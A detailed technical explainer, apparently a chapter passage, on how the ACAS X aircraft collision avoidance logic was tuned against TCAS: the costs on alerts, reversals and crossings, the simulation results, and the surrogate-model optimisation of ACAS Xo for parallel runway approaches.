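*expected cost = alert cost + (rate cost × change of vertical rate) + expected cost of what follows.*

Suppose the rate cost in the example is 0.003 for every 1,000 ft/min of change, and the alert cost is 0.01. "Level off" now has a total cost of 0.010 + 0.003 + 0.004 = 0.017, and the descent has a total cost of 0.010 + 0.0075 + 0.001 = 0.0185, so the logic issues "Level off". It would still issue the descent if levelling off left a risk of 0.010, because the total for "Level off" would then be 0.023. With these figures, the logic selects the milder advisory as long as it adds less than 0.0045 to the risk of an NMAC.

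The developers could build the new cost into the table without adding states, because the cost depends only on the advisory and the aircraft's own vertical rate, both of which the model already includes.

They also raised the general alert cost. The rate cost alone would not discourage an advisory such as "Do not climb", which requires no change from an aircraft in level flight. It might even encourage one, since an early "Do not climb" can prevent the need for a later descent that would incur the rate cost. The higher general cost probably kept such advisories from becoming more frequent.

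Over the next six runs, "Level off" and preventive advisories replaced many of the climbs and descents, and the overall alert rate stayed low. ACAS X now usually began with the mildest advisory that seemed safe, whereas TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and weakens it once there is enough room. As a result, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to "Level off" more than 9,200 times in the simulations, while ACAS X did so 14 times.

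Preferring mild advisories reduces safety. In the invented example, choosing "Level off" raises the risk of an NMAC from 0.001 to 0.004. Holland and colleagues report that all nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, but they give the risk ratio only for the last one, so the effect of this change on safety is unknown. They also do not give the sizes of the two costs or the separate effect of each. The rate cost may have been responsible for nearly all of the combined effect.

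### Results of the ninth run

The risk ratio of 1.48% reported in 2013, compared with 3.60% for TCAS, is for the ninth version. Some alert figures differ between the paper's text and its summary table. For example, the overall reduction in alerts is 50% in the text and 59% in the table. The figures here are from the table.

| | Reduction compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 59% |
| All alerts | 59% |
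| Disruptive alerts | 28% |
| All alerts, 500 ft visual separation | 67% |
| Disruptive alerts, 500 ft visual separation | 58% |
| All alerts, 1,000 ft level-offs | 71% |
| Disruptive alerts, 1,000 ft level-offs | 55% |

Disruptive alerts fell by much less than alerts in general, so even after the tuning, an ACAS X alert was about 1.8 times as likely as a TCAS alert to be a climb or descent. This is less worrying than it sounds because many of the alerts that disappeared were mild ones in encounters that were never dangerous. A larger share of the remaining encounters were probably real conflicts, in which a climb or descent was justified. Pilots would still have received fewer climb and descend advisories in total than with TCAS, which was not true of the first three versions.

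The reductions were largest in the situations the team had targeted. It had singled out three normal procedures that often set off TCAS. In the first, two aircraft pass 500 ft apart vertically, one under air traffic control and the other flying by sight. This procedure accounted for about half the recorded TCAS alerts, so it had a large influence on the total. In the second, one aircraft flies level while another climbs or descends towards it and levels off 1,000 ft away. TCAS does not account for the level-off, so it predicts a conflict. The separate ACAS Xo logic handles the third procedure, approaches to closely spaced parallel runways.

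Disruptive alerts fell by 58% and 55% in the first two procedures but by 28% overall, so the reduction in the remaining encounters must have been less than 28%.

The 500 ft result matters mainly in the United States, because other countries seldom use this form of visual separation. The level-off result matters more widely, because European monitoring had also found many TCAS alerts in level-offs and there was general agreement that these alerts should become rarer.

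Some alerts remained in both procedures. Holland and colleagues suspected that these came from pilots holding altitude imprecisely, aircraft failing to level off, and errors in the surveillance data. They examined individual encounters with remaining corrective alerts and found support for these explanations. Alerts caused by imprecise altitude holding or surveillance errors are a nuisance, but it would be hard to remove them by changing the costs without also removing some alerts for aircraft that fail to level off.

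The benefit was uneven across airspace and users, although no group in the summary table had more alerts than with TCAS:

| Group | Reduction in alerts |
|---|---|
| Class A (high altitude, all traffic under air traffic control) | 82% |
| Class B (around the busiest airports) | 74% |
| Class C (around medium-sized airports) | 47% |
| Class D (around smaller airports with a control tower) | 25% |
| Other airspace | 62% |
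| Major airlines | 62% |
| Regional airlines | 64% |
| Business jets | 52% |

Alerts fell by between 43% (St Louis and Seattle) and 67% (Portland, Oregon) in the listed terminal areas, which are the airspace around major airports. In the New York area, which had more than 27,000 recorded encounters, they fell by 60%. Holland and colleagues also report that ACAS X created no new areas of frequent alerts there, but this is weak evidence because the recordings contain only encounters in which TCAS had alerted.

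The same bias inflates all the alert reductions. ACAS X almost certainly alerts less often than TCAS, since the plots show a smaller alerting region, but the true reduction may be less than 59%.

The reduction in alerts also depends on which encounters the analysts include. Castle gives a count for Run 9, the version for the 2013 flight test, on a set that also contained parallel approaches, formation flights and all military traffic. ACAS X alerted in 98,546 of these encounters and TCAS in 140,265, a 30% reduction and about half the published figure.

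Kochenderfer and colleagues had published interim results after six runs, and these show a similar effect. They put the reduction in alerts at 40%. Their chart gives these numbers of alerts:

| | TCAS | ACAS X after six runs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft visual separation | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| 1,000 ft level-offs | 2,023 | 444 |
| Parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 |
| Other | 36,792 | 29,144 |

The total falls by 34%, or by 40% if the parallel approaches are excluded. The interim risk ratio was 4.80%, which is 46% lower than the 8.96% for TCAS.

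Between the interim report and the ninth run, the reduction in alerts rose from 56% to 67% for the 500 ft encounters but fell from 78% to 71% for the level-offs. The team may have accepted a slightly smaller reduction for level-offs to get a larger one for the 500 ft encounters. The change could also come from a different simulation set-up.

### Equal to or better than TCAS on every metric

The first three runs show why the developers required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every metric separately. Those versions had a lower risk ratio than TCAS and fewer alerts overall, so they would have passed a test based on those two totals alone. But they would have given pilots more disruptive alerts than TCAS did.

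The rule protects small groups of users in the same way. Alerts in Class D airspace fell by only 25%. If the team had looked just at the total, it could have let Class D alerts rise and offset the increase with a slightly larger reduction around the busiest airports.

Comparing each version with TCAS is also practical, because designers can reject one that does worse on some metric without deciding how many extra descents are worth one NMAC prevented. TCAS's alert rates were a nuisance, but pilots, airlines and regulators had worked with them for about two decades, and a system that did no worse on any metric would be hard to oppose.

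In its Concept of Operations, the Federal Aviation Administration required any new system to maintain the safety level of TCAS II, but it was more flexible about alerts. It expected safety to fall in many scenarios as unnecessary alerts became rarer, and it wanted all parties to understand and accept that trade-off. It also called for measures of success to be set for each scenario before testing began. These could be higher or lower than the TCAS figure, whereas the rule that Holland and colleagues describe always starts from that figure.

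TCAS is a questionable standard for some of the metrics, because its figures are by-products of its hand-written rules and there is no reason to think that each one is at the right level. More than 80% of TCAS alerts occur in normal operations, so a system that only matched TCAS there would still be a nuisance. TCAS seldom needs to strengthen an advisory, but this is partly because it often starts with a severe one, which a better system should not copy. A system that starts with mild advisories will have to strengthen some of them, and the ninth version did this slightly more often than TCAS. Holland and colleagues explained and accepted this difference, so their final version did not strictly satisfy their own rule.

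Parallel approaches were a larger exception. After six runs, ACAS X issued over a third more alerts in them than TCAS did. Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed this to the model used in the optimisation, which did not represent parallel approaches. Handling them in ACAS Xo was a sensible engineering decision, because a separate table can allow for aircraft that fly close together on purpose. But ACAS Xo applies that table only to an aircraft that the crew has selected, and uses the ordinary logic for all others. The 2013 summary table has no figure for parallel approaches, where the ordinary logic had done worst, so it does not show how that logic compared with TCAS in them.

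Many of the metrics came from TCAS as well. The team had collected the TCAS design requirements, the reasons behind them, and the concerns that pilots had raised when TCAS was new. Using this material helped the team avoid repeating old mistakes, but it gave less protection against faults that TCAS never had. The team could find those only by reading encounters, looking at plots or flying the simulator.

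European organisations later used a different approach. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes safety and operational indicators in two tiers of importance, each with a proposed threshold of acceptability. A system can therefore do worse than TCAS on a minor indicator and still pass, but someone has to decide which indicators are minor and how much worse is acceptable.

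TCAS remained the benchmark in European regulation. In a regulatory text, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, names ACAS Xa as the only ACAS X variant with demonstrated equivalence to TCAS II version 7.1 in European airspace. A system can be equivalent in this sense and still do worse than TCAS on some metrics. According to EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), a later version of ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories than TCAS and was safer overall. But it caused more vertical deviations of over 300 ft, and it was less safe than TCAS when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 ft. The loss of safety in that band was about a tenth of the overall gain or less, and EUROCONTROL recommended accepting the system for European operations.

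## Reversals, altitude crossings and strengthened advisories

The first version of the logic in the fifteen-month campaign reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. Holland and colleagues judged this unacceptable because pilots would have heard contradictory orders in quick succession.

TCAS reverses an advisory in two situations. The first is when two equipped aircraft choose the same direction at the same moment and one of them has to switch. The second is when the present advisory will no longer give enough separation, for example because one aircraft is following the other down in a vertical chase. TCAS allows only one of these geometric reversals. The first version of ACAS X evidently had no such limit.

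### How ten reversals can each seem worthwhile

The logic compares expected costs every second. If the reversal cost is finite, it reverses an advisory whenever doing so lowers the expected cost of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) by more than the reversal cost. For example, if two aircraft are close to the same altitude, an NMAC costs 1 and a reversal costs 0.01 (invented figures), the logic reverses when that would lower the probability of an NMAC by more than 0.01.

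| Time | Advisory in force | Risk if it stays | Risk after a reversal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Climb | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 2 s | Descend | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.020 |
| 4 s | Climb | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 6 s | Descend | 0.140 | 0.110 | 0.030 |

Every reduction is larger than 0.01, so the logic reverses four times. Meanwhile the risk more than doubles, because each new advisory undoes the movement the last one started. With a reversal cost of 0.02, the logic would have kept the first climb, and the aircraft would probably have gained enough room to avoid the later, riskier choices.

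Holland and colleagues do not give the cause of the ten reversals, which dynamic programming should avoid because it is meant to look ahead. *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013), a master's thesis from the same programme, describes several features of the model that would allow them. Asmar explains that the table assumes all uncertainty about the state will disappear after one second, so it makes no allowance for a run of decisions that each follow a new measurement error. The state also includes the advisory in force but no count of earlier changes, so a tenth reversal costs the same as the first.

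The pilot model adds to the problem. The table assumes a one-in-six chance that the pilot responds in any second, which gives each new advisory a 31% chance of taking effect within two seconds. The pilots in Asmar's simulations always take five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds to respond to a later one. If advisories change every two seconds, each one is replaced before such a pilot responds to it. The model also doesn't represent the confusion of a real crew.

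### A higher cost and a ban

The tuning team raised the cost of a reversal and put an infinite cost on any further reversal in the same encounter.

Holland and colleagues do not say how much they raised the reversal cost. Asmar lists the costs in use in spring 2013, after several rounds of tuning. His NMAC cost is 0.65, so the last column gives the others rescaled for comparison with the 2011 costs.

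| Event | Cost in 2011 | Cost in 2013 | Cost in 2013 if an NMAC costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 | 0.0005 to 0.0023 | 0.0008 to 0.0035 |
| Reversal | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0123 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0077 |
| Weakening | none | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

Relative to the cost of an NMAC, the reversal cost was only about a quarter higher than in 2011. The alert cost had fallen by about two thirds or more, so the reversal cost, once equal to the alert cost, was now at least three and a half times as high. The campaign may have started from different numbers, so the table does not show the exact increase the team made.

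Unlike the other costs, the infinite cost outweighs any reduction in risk, even from a 100% chance of an NMAC to zero. It therefore works as a rule rather than a trade-off between reversals and collisions, much like the TCAS rule that allows a single geometric reversal.

The rule is a disadvantage when the intruder changes direction twice and a second reversal would have helped. Holland and colleagues do not report how often that happened. The ban is still easy to defend, because the table overestimates what a second or third reversal can achieve with a real crew. A cost that rose with each reversal would have been a milder remedy.

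Asmar's offline costs assign a finite cost of 1 to changes of advisory that the designers wanted to prohibit, such as going straight from "Climb" to "Do not climb". This is enough to rule them out because the logic can always choose to give no advisory, which has a cost of at most about 0.65 even if an NMAC is certain.

### Where the ban is applied

To enforce the ban, the system must record that it has already reversed. Asmar's state variable for the advisory doesn't record this. It distinguishes a descent ordered as the first advisory from one ordered later, but the later descent may be either a reversal of a climb or a strengthening of "Do not climb". His list of permitted changes also lets the logic switch between a later descent and a later climb any number of times.

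The developers could have added a yes-or-no variable for "has already reversed", but this would have roughly doubled the table, which had about 15 million states. Alternatively, the on-board computer could keep the record and add the cost during flight. Asmar explains that online costs are used in general because the offline cost can depend only on the current state and action, so any cost that depends on past events requires either a new state variable or an online cost.

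The ban was therefore probably an online cost, though neither source confirms it. Holland and colleagues describe both remedies as changes to the cost function, which might suggest the table. But they also attribute the coordination of two equipped aircraft to the cost function, and Asmar's standard version handles that on board. His own list of online costs has no limit on the number of reversals. It has a temporary charge on early ones:

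| Online cost | When it applies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Low altitude | Any advisory below about 1,000 ft, with higher limits for descents | Infinite |
| Change of advisory | Within 10 s of issuing the current advisory | 0.05 for a reversal or for ending the advisory, 0.025 for other changes |
| Restart | Within 10 s of ending an advisory | 0.05 |
| New track | In the first 3 s of tracking an intruder | Infinite |
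| Coordination | An advisory incompatible with the other aircraft's message | Infinite |

Three of these are rules. The low-altitude rule comes from TCAS and also needs memory, because it has two thresholds. A climbing aircraft gets no advisories until it passes 1,100 ft, while a descending one can get them until it passes 900 ft. With a single threshold, advisories could switch on and off for an aircraft flying close to it. The new-track rule gives the tracking software's estimates time to settle before the system acts on them.

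Including the offline cost, a reversal in the first ten seconds costs 0.058, equivalent to a 9% chance of an NMAC. After ten seconds, the equivalent chance drops back to 1.2%. The higher early cost would discourage a reversal every two seconds but still permit one in an emergency.

An infinite online cost can also cause a reversal. Asmar describes an encounter in which the systems on both aircraft issue climb advisories after 18 seconds. The system with the lower transponder address has priority and sends a message prohibiting the other aircraft from climbing. A second later, the other system has an infinite cost on every climb and switches to a descent. Holland and colleagues do not say whether their ban also covered reversals forced in this way. If it did, one infinite cost could rule out every climb and the other could rule out every descent for an aircraft that had already reversed once.

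The main weakness of online costs is that the table is computed without them. Asmar notes that, for coordination, the expected costs assume the aircraft will be free to choose any advisory later, although a message may prevent it. He tested the effect by applying the coordination penalties either online or in the table. With a limited set of coordination rules, the risk ratio was 0.292% with the online penalties and 0.228% with most of them in the table. With the full set, the figures were 0.185% and 0.183%, although the table used for the second figure had five times as many states. A ban on further reversals is a different kind of restriction, but these results suggest that a well-designed online cost need not reduce safety much.

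### Avoiding the reversal cost by ending the advisory

A reversal cost applies only when the logic changes directly from one direction to the other. It does not apply when the logic ends a climb advisory, gives none for a second or two, and then issues a descent advisory. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) call this a split advisory in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They found it in the 2011 logic using probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely an event is over all the paths a model allows.

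In one example, the equipped aircraft is descending at 2,500 ft/min from 830 ft above a level intruder, and its pilot always responds immediately. After about 19 seconds, the intruder also starts to descend. The logic issues a climb advisory, withdraws it two seconds later when the intruder stops descending, and after another second issues a descend advisory, which it then strengthens. The pilots would experience this as a reversal, but a count of direct reversals would not include it.

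Such sequences came mainly from pilots who did not follow the advisory. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest the costs as another possible cause. A reversal cost 0.01, while ending the old alert and issuing a new one cost very slightly less, at 0.0099 (0.01 for the new alert minus a 0.0001 reward for ending the old one).

Raising the reversal cost makes it more attractive to end an advisory and then issue a new one instead of reversing it. A ban on further reversals has the same effect, unless the on-board record survives the end of the advisory. Asmar's restart cost only partly discourages this. For example, if the vertical closing speed is below 3,000 ft/min and the alert cost is treated as a single charge, a new alert costs 0.0023 in the table and a reversal costs 0.008. In the first ten seconds, the online charge is 0.05 for either ending or reversing the advisory, so it does not affect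 the choice between them. The restart cost of 0.05 applies only later, when the logic is about to issue the new advisory. It can therefore block the new advisory after the old one has already ended, which can sometimes leave the pilots without an instruction when the threat returns.

When a message from the other aircraft rules out the direction of the current advisory, the next-best action may be to end the advisory, and the logic might then issue the opposite advisory a few seconds later. Asmar added a large online cost for ending the advisory in that situation, so that the logic reverses it at once.

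Online costs served a similar purpose in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which can also order turns. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a penalty on giving a weak turn or no advisory just after a strong turn, so that the system does not end strong alerts too early. When the researchers replaced the large table with a neural network, the online costs no longer adjusted its behaviour properly, which the researchers expected to cause more reversals and split advisories. Training the network on decisions that already included the online costs brought its behaviour closer to the table's.

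### When a reversal or a crossing is acceptable

The tuning team wanted to keep some reversals. Analysts examined many reversals by hand to see what had happened after the first advisory. The simulated pilot of the equipped aircraft always responded in the standard way, so pilot error could not have caused the reversals. The analysts accepted a reversal only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created an unsafe vertical chase. If the intruder had not manoeuvred towards the equipped aircraft, the logic should have chosen a better first advisory.

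Raising the reversal cost makes the logic more likely to keep its first advisory, even when that advisory is bad. The team therefore also had to change how the logic chose first advisories. Many of the bad ones were altitude crossings.

The first version issued 54% more crossing advisories than TCAS. It reversed many of them when crossing turned out not to be the best option, so the extra crossings contributed to the extra reversals. A crossing advisory depends on both aircraft continuing roughly as they are. If an intruder that was climbing quickly levels off, the equipped aircraft may be descending straight towards it.

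Crossings are sometimes necessary. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 ft/min and an intruder 300 ft above it is descending at the same rate. They will be at the same altitude in four and a half seconds. A pilot who takes five seconds to begin responding to a descend order would react only after the aircraft had crossed, so it is safer to keep climbing. TCAS announces such an advisory as "Maintain vertical speed, crossing maintain", because pilots may otherwise think that an order to fly towards the intruder is a mistake. A crossing can also contradict the controller's clearance, since controllers do not normally have aircraft cross altitudes when they are horizontally close.

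Holland and colleagues wanted crossings only when the aircraft were closing quickly in the vertical direction. They do not list the costs they changed to achieve this, but several terms in Asmar's table fit that aim:

- A crossing that starts with more than 500 ft between the aircraft costs an extra 0.01, which is more than a reversal.
- The cost per unit of change in vertical rate is 0.0004 during a crossing and 0.00003 otherwise. Continuing at the present rate is therefore much cheaper than starting a new manoeuvre through the intruder's altitude.
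- A preventive advisory during a crossing costs 1, which amounts to a ban.
- Alerts are cheaper when the vertical closing speed is above 3,000 ft/min.

By the ninth run, altitude crossings were 53% below the TCAS figure and about 70% below that of the first version. Part of the difference from TCAS comes from fewer alerts. In nearly 40% of the encounters where TCAS issued a crossing advisory, ACAS X gave no alert, and in many of those the aircraft would have passed each other at a safe horizontal distance. The encounters without an alert could account for up to three quarters of the reduction from TCAS. The rest would come from better choices of direction or timing.

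Reversals fell to about a third of the TCAS figure. Holland and colleagues report a reduction of 68% in their text and 65% in their summary table, without explaining the difference. On either figure, reversals fell by more than 90% between the first run and the ninth. There is no breakdown of how much the higher cost, the ban and the better crossings each contributed. The ban was meant to rule out sequences like the one with ten reversals, and it may have contributed little to the total reduction if encounters with several reversals were rare.

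A later version of ACAS Xa kept some advantage over TCAS. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* lists fewer reversals, fewer unnecessary alerts and about 20% fewer near mid-air collisions among the expected benefits.

### One encounter, four announcements or two

In the 500 ft encounter from Holland and colleagues, the aircraft are on tracks at right angles, and the intruder climbs and then levels off below the equipped aircraft. TCAS issues a descend advisory, then a climb advisory and then "Level off", while ACAS X issues only "Level off".

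The first TCAS advisory, to descend, makes sense if both aircraft continue in a straight line, because the intruder would end up above. Once the intruder has levelled off, descending leads towards it, so TCAS has to reverse the advisory. It announces "Clear of conflict" well after the aircraft have passed. The first advisory was a poor one by the test for an acceptable reversal, because the intruder only levelled off and did not manoeuvre towards the equipped aircraft.

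With ACAS X, "Clear of conflict" comes shortly after the closest approach, and the pilots hear two announcements instead of four. The slightly later alert probably helps because it leaves more time to see whether the intruder will keep climbing. "Level off" is also safer if the prediction is wrong, because it keeps the aircraft on its own side of the intruder's altitude.

The summary table lists 96% fewer "yo-yo" advisories and 98% fewer complex sequences than with TCAS. The table doesn't define either term, but the reductions are consistent with this example and with the near-disappearance of weakenings to "Level off".

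### More strengthenings

ACAS X strengthened advisories 6% more often than TCAS because its initial advisories were milder and sometimes were not enough when the separation kept shrinking.

The 6% understates the change for a pilot who receives an advisory, because ACAS X issued far fewer of them. Combining the totals with the 59% reduction in alerts gives these rates:

| | Total compared with TCAS | Number per alert compared with TCAS |
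|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 65% fewer | 15% fewer |
| Crossings | 53% fewer | 15% more |
| Strengthenings | 6% more | 2.6 times as many |

If alerts fell by only 50%, the figure in the paper's text, there were still about twice as many strengthenings per alert as with TCAS, and slightly fewer crossings per alert. Some of the increase in strengthenings is to be expected, because most of the alerts that disappeared were in harmless encounters that would not have needed one.

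A strengthened advisory is still a burden on the crew, because pilots who are already responding must respond more strongly with less time left. But they keep moving in the same direction, so it is easier to follow than a reversal. Asmar's online cost of 0.025 also applies to strengthening an advisory in the first ten seconds, which discourages quick changes but may keep a mild advisory in force for too long.

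A mild advisory can be enough if it comes early. In one of Asmar's examples, TCAS predicts enough separation until 29 seconds into the encounter. It then issues a climb advisory, too late to prevent an NMAC, and the aircraft pass 84 ft apart vertically. ACAS X issues "Do not descend" after 16 seconds, while its aircraft is descending at 1,500 ft/min, and the two pass 585 ft apart vertically without ACAS X strengthening the advisory.

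## Automated tuning for parallel runway approaches

Hand tuning had worked least well on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, which the developers left to ACAS Xo. Smith (2013) used a search program to find settings for ACAS Xo in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, an MIT master's thesis from the same Lincoln Laboratory group. Kochenderfer was one of the thesis's two supervisors.

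### Slow closure and sudden turns

In poor visibility, US rules at the time allowed independent approaches only to runways at least 4,300 ft apart, or 3,000 ft apart with a special radar and an extra controller. Airports with closer runways therefore handled fewer landings in cloud. TCAS alerted so often on parallel approaches that many pilots set it to give only traffic alerts. From October 2010 to March 2011, parallel approaches accounted for 13% of the resolution advisories recorded in busy US regions, and 92.6% of those around San Francisco.

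On a parallel approach, two aircraft may fly side by side at similar speeds. They close so slowly that the estimated time to a conflict can be long even when they are near each other, and a small turn can shorten that time abruptly. Pilots may also turn towards the other aircraft as they line up with the runway, weave slightly as they settle on the radio beam that marks its centreline, or overtake the other aircraft. These manoeuvres are normal, but they can look like the start of a blunder, in which one aircraft leaves its path and heads for the other.

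The en-route settings of ACAS Xa suit aircraft that normally stay much further apart than those on parallel approaches. They define a conflict as a horizontal miss of less than about 1,000 ft, and when aircraft are within about 3,000 ft of each other, they apply a special calculation for slow closure. On runways 3,000 ft apart, aircraft are ordinarily near the 3,000 ft limit throughout the approach.

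The logic cannot simply wait until a blunder is obvious. Smith calculated the latest useful moment for an alert as

*t = T − m,*

where T is the time from the start of the blunder to the NMAC, and m is the time the other pilot needs to respond and climb or descend clear. He took the worst combination of speeds and positions for runways 3,000 ft apart, with a pilot who reacts after five seconds and then climbs or descends at 2,500 ft/min. If the blundering aircraft suddenly changes course by 30°, the alert must come within nine seconds. At 45° it must come within four, and at 70° even an immediate alert is too late.

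### From 46 design parameters to five

The ACAS X logic had 46 design parameters. Smith used existing knowledge of the system to pick eight that might matter on parallel approaches, then ran a screening study on them. The study measured the "elementary effect" of each parameter, which in its standard form is

*effect of parameter i = [f(x with parameter i raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ.*

Here x is a setting of all the parameters, f is a performance metric such as the risk ratio, and Δ is the step size. Repeating the calculation from different starting settings gives a mean and a standard deviation for the effect. A mean far from zero indicates a strong effect, and a large standard deviation indicates that the effect depends on the values of the other parameters.

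| Design parameter | Mean effect on risk ratio | Mean effect on alert rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert cost (when lowered) | −0.064 | +0.305 | Yes |
| Alerting time during horizontal conflict | −0.068 | +0.437 | Yes |
| Horizontal conflict definition | −0.036 | +0.204 | Yes |
| Vertical conflict definition | −0.024 | +0.567 | Yes |
| Slow-closure range | +0.037 | +0.074 | Yes |
| Slow-closure closing speed | +0.019 | +0.013 | No |
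| Assumed sideways acceleration of the intruder | −0.001 | +0.041 | No |
| Cost of a "Maintain" advisory below 1,500 ft/min | 0.000 | 0.000 | No |

ACAS X normally stops issuing advisories once the aircraft are in horizontal conflict. The alerting time is how many seconds it may continue issuing them after that, which matters when two aircraft converge slowly. The slow-closure range is the distance at which the logic starts using vertical as well as horizontal information to estimate the time to conflict.

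Choosing which parameters to keep was partly a matter of judgement. The closing-speed threshold affected the risk ratio almost as much as the vertical conflict definition, but it hardly affected alerts. For the kept parameters, the standard deviations were often about as large as the means, so the best value of one parameter depends on the others, making them hard to tune one at a time.

Only the alert cost is a cost in the usual sense. The two conflict definitions determine which outcomes incur the NMAC cost when the computer calculates the logic table. The other two parameters govern when the logic may alert and how it estimates time.

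### Costs inside the logic and a score outside it

The search involves two objectives. Inside the logic, dynamic programming minimises the expected cost, as in every version of ACAS X. Outside it, the search program runs the finished logic in simulation and gives it a score:

*score = 0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × nuisance alert rate.*

The nuisance alert rate is the share of harmless encounters in which the system alerts. A lower score is better. The program can set the alert cost and the logic's internal conflict definitions anywhere within their ranges, but the outer score always uses the real NMAC definition of 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

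Each test used the same 100,000 encounters. Smith and his colleagues made them by pairing tracks from a library of about 140,000 real instrument approaches and placing them on runways 3,000 ft apart. The simulated sensors had errors, and the simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds for a later one. Without a collision avoidance system, 1,429 of the encounters ended in an NMAC.

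With these weights, one more NMAC raises the score by 0.95/1,429, or about 0.00066, and one more nuisance alert raises it by 0.05/98,571, or about 0.0000005. One NMAC therefore counts as much as about 1,310 nuisance alerts.

The ratio of 1,310 nuisance alerts to one NMAC depends on the encounters as well as the weights. In a set with a tenth as many NMACs, the same weights would make one NMAC equivalent to about 13,000 nuisance alerts. The tuning set deliberately overrepresented dangerous encounters. It included three kinds of blunder, each at a rate of one per hundred approaches, and favoured tracks with large deviations by a factor of up to 1,000. Real approaches produce far fewer NMACs, so logic tuned to allow 1,310 nuisance alerts for each NMAC prevented in this set would allow many more for each one prevented in service.

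The alert cost inside the logic implies a different rate. The search settled on 0.0038, so if an NMAC cost 1, as it did in 2011, one NMAC would count as much as about 263 alerts. The two rates don't have to agree, because the inner rate is whatever value helps to produce the results the developers want, as expressed by the outer rate.

### Predicting the score of an untested setting

Trying just four values of each parameter would have meant testing 1,024 settings on 100,000 encounters each. Smith therefore used a surrogate model, a formula that predicts the score of an untested setting from the scores of tested ones.

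The search began with 40 settings from a Latin hypercube, a sampling plan that divides each parameter's range into equal slices and samples each slice once, so a small number of points covers the whole range. Many such plans exist, and Smith's program selected one whose points were well separated.

It then fitted a Kriging model to the 40 scores. Mining engineers developed Kriging to estimate the amount of ore between drill holes. It assumes that settings close to each other have similar scores, and expresses the similarity between settings x and x′ as a correlation:

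*corr(x, x′) = exp(−Σⱼ θⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|^pⱼ).*

The sum Σ runs over the five parameters, and xⱼ is the value of parameter j. The number θⱼ sets how quickly the similarity fades as that parameter changes, and pⱼ, which lies between 1 and 2, sets how smooth the change is. Two identical settings have a correlation of 1. The predicted score of a new setting is

*ŷ(x) = μ + ψᵀΨ⁻¹(y − 1μ).*

Here y is the column of measured scores and **1** is a column of ones. Ψ is the matrix of correlations between all pairs of tested settings, and ψ is the column of correlations between the new setting and each tested one. The superscript T turns a column into a row, and Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of Ψ. The prediction is a general level μ, adjusted according to the scores of similar settings. The inverse matrix keeps a cluster of nearly identical settings from being counted several times.

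The general level and the variance of the scores come from the data:

*μ = (1ᵀΨ⁻¹y) / (1ᵀΨ⁻¹1)*

*σ² = (y − 1μ)ᵀΨ⁻¹(y − 1μ) / n,*

where n is the number of tested settings. To find θ and p, a genetic algorithm looked for the values that make the measured scores most likely, which are those with the highest value of

*−(n/2) ln σ² − ½ ln |Ψ|,*

where |Ψ| is the determinant of Ψ.

### Choosing the next setting to test

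The model also estimates its own error, s, which is small near tested settings and larger far from them. The program used both the prediction and the error to calculate the expected improvement of each candidate:

*E = (b − ŷ) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (b − ŷ)/s.*

In this formula, b is the best score so far, Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ is the height of the normal curve at z. The first term favours settings with a good predicted score, and the second favours settings whose score is uncertain.

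Suppose, with invented figures, that the best score so far is 0.0080.

| | Predicted score | Error | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting near the current best | 0.0079 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
| Setting in an unexplored area | 0.0090 | 0.0020 | 0.00040 |

The program would test the second setting, even though its predicted score is worse than the current best, because there is a fair chance that its true score is much better.

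After each test, the program refitted the model and chose again. It added 80 settings in this way, for a total of 120 settings and 12 million simulated encounters.

### The chosen settings

The 103rd setting had the lowest score, 0.0078. Smith gives the changes from the en-route settings as percentages, so the en-route values below are approximate.

| | En route | Range searched | Chosen | Change |
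|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert cost | 0.0025 | 0.0025–0.0050 | 0.0038 | +50% |
| Alerting time during horizontal conflict | 3 s | 4–7 s | 5 s | +67% |
| Horizontal conflict definition | 1,000 ft | 200–400 ft | 278 ft | −72% |
| Vertical conflict definition | 100 ft | 0–100 ft | 90 ft | −10% |
| Slow-closure range | 3,000 ft | 1,500–2,500 ft | 2,000 ft | −33% |

Three of the en-route values lie outside the ranges searched, so the program could not have returned them. Smith had therefore in effect decided the direction of those three changes beforehand. He writes that experts could probably have worked out the direction of all five changes, and that the program contributed by finding the right amounts.

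The logic is now set to prevent misses of less than 278 ft by 90 ft, a smaller region than the real NMAC. It still prevents nearly all real NMACs, probably because it accounts for uncertainty in how the aircraft will move and acts before the miss distance is known. Using the real NMAC definition in the logic would have scored worse if it had caused more nuisance alerts.

On the tuning encounters, the new settings did better than TCAS in every respect that Smith reports:

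| | ACAS Xo | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs | 2 | 7 |
| Risk ratio | 0.0014 | 0.0049 |
| Nuisance alert rate | 12.9% | 35.8% |
| Encounters with a strengthening | 596 | 1,562 |
| Encounters with a reversal | 236 | 2,283 |

The safety advantage is based on only five encounters. Both of the remaining NMACs with ACAS Xo happened near the ground, where neither system is allowed to issue advisories. The difference in nuisance alerts is much more certain because it is based on more than 22,000 encounters.

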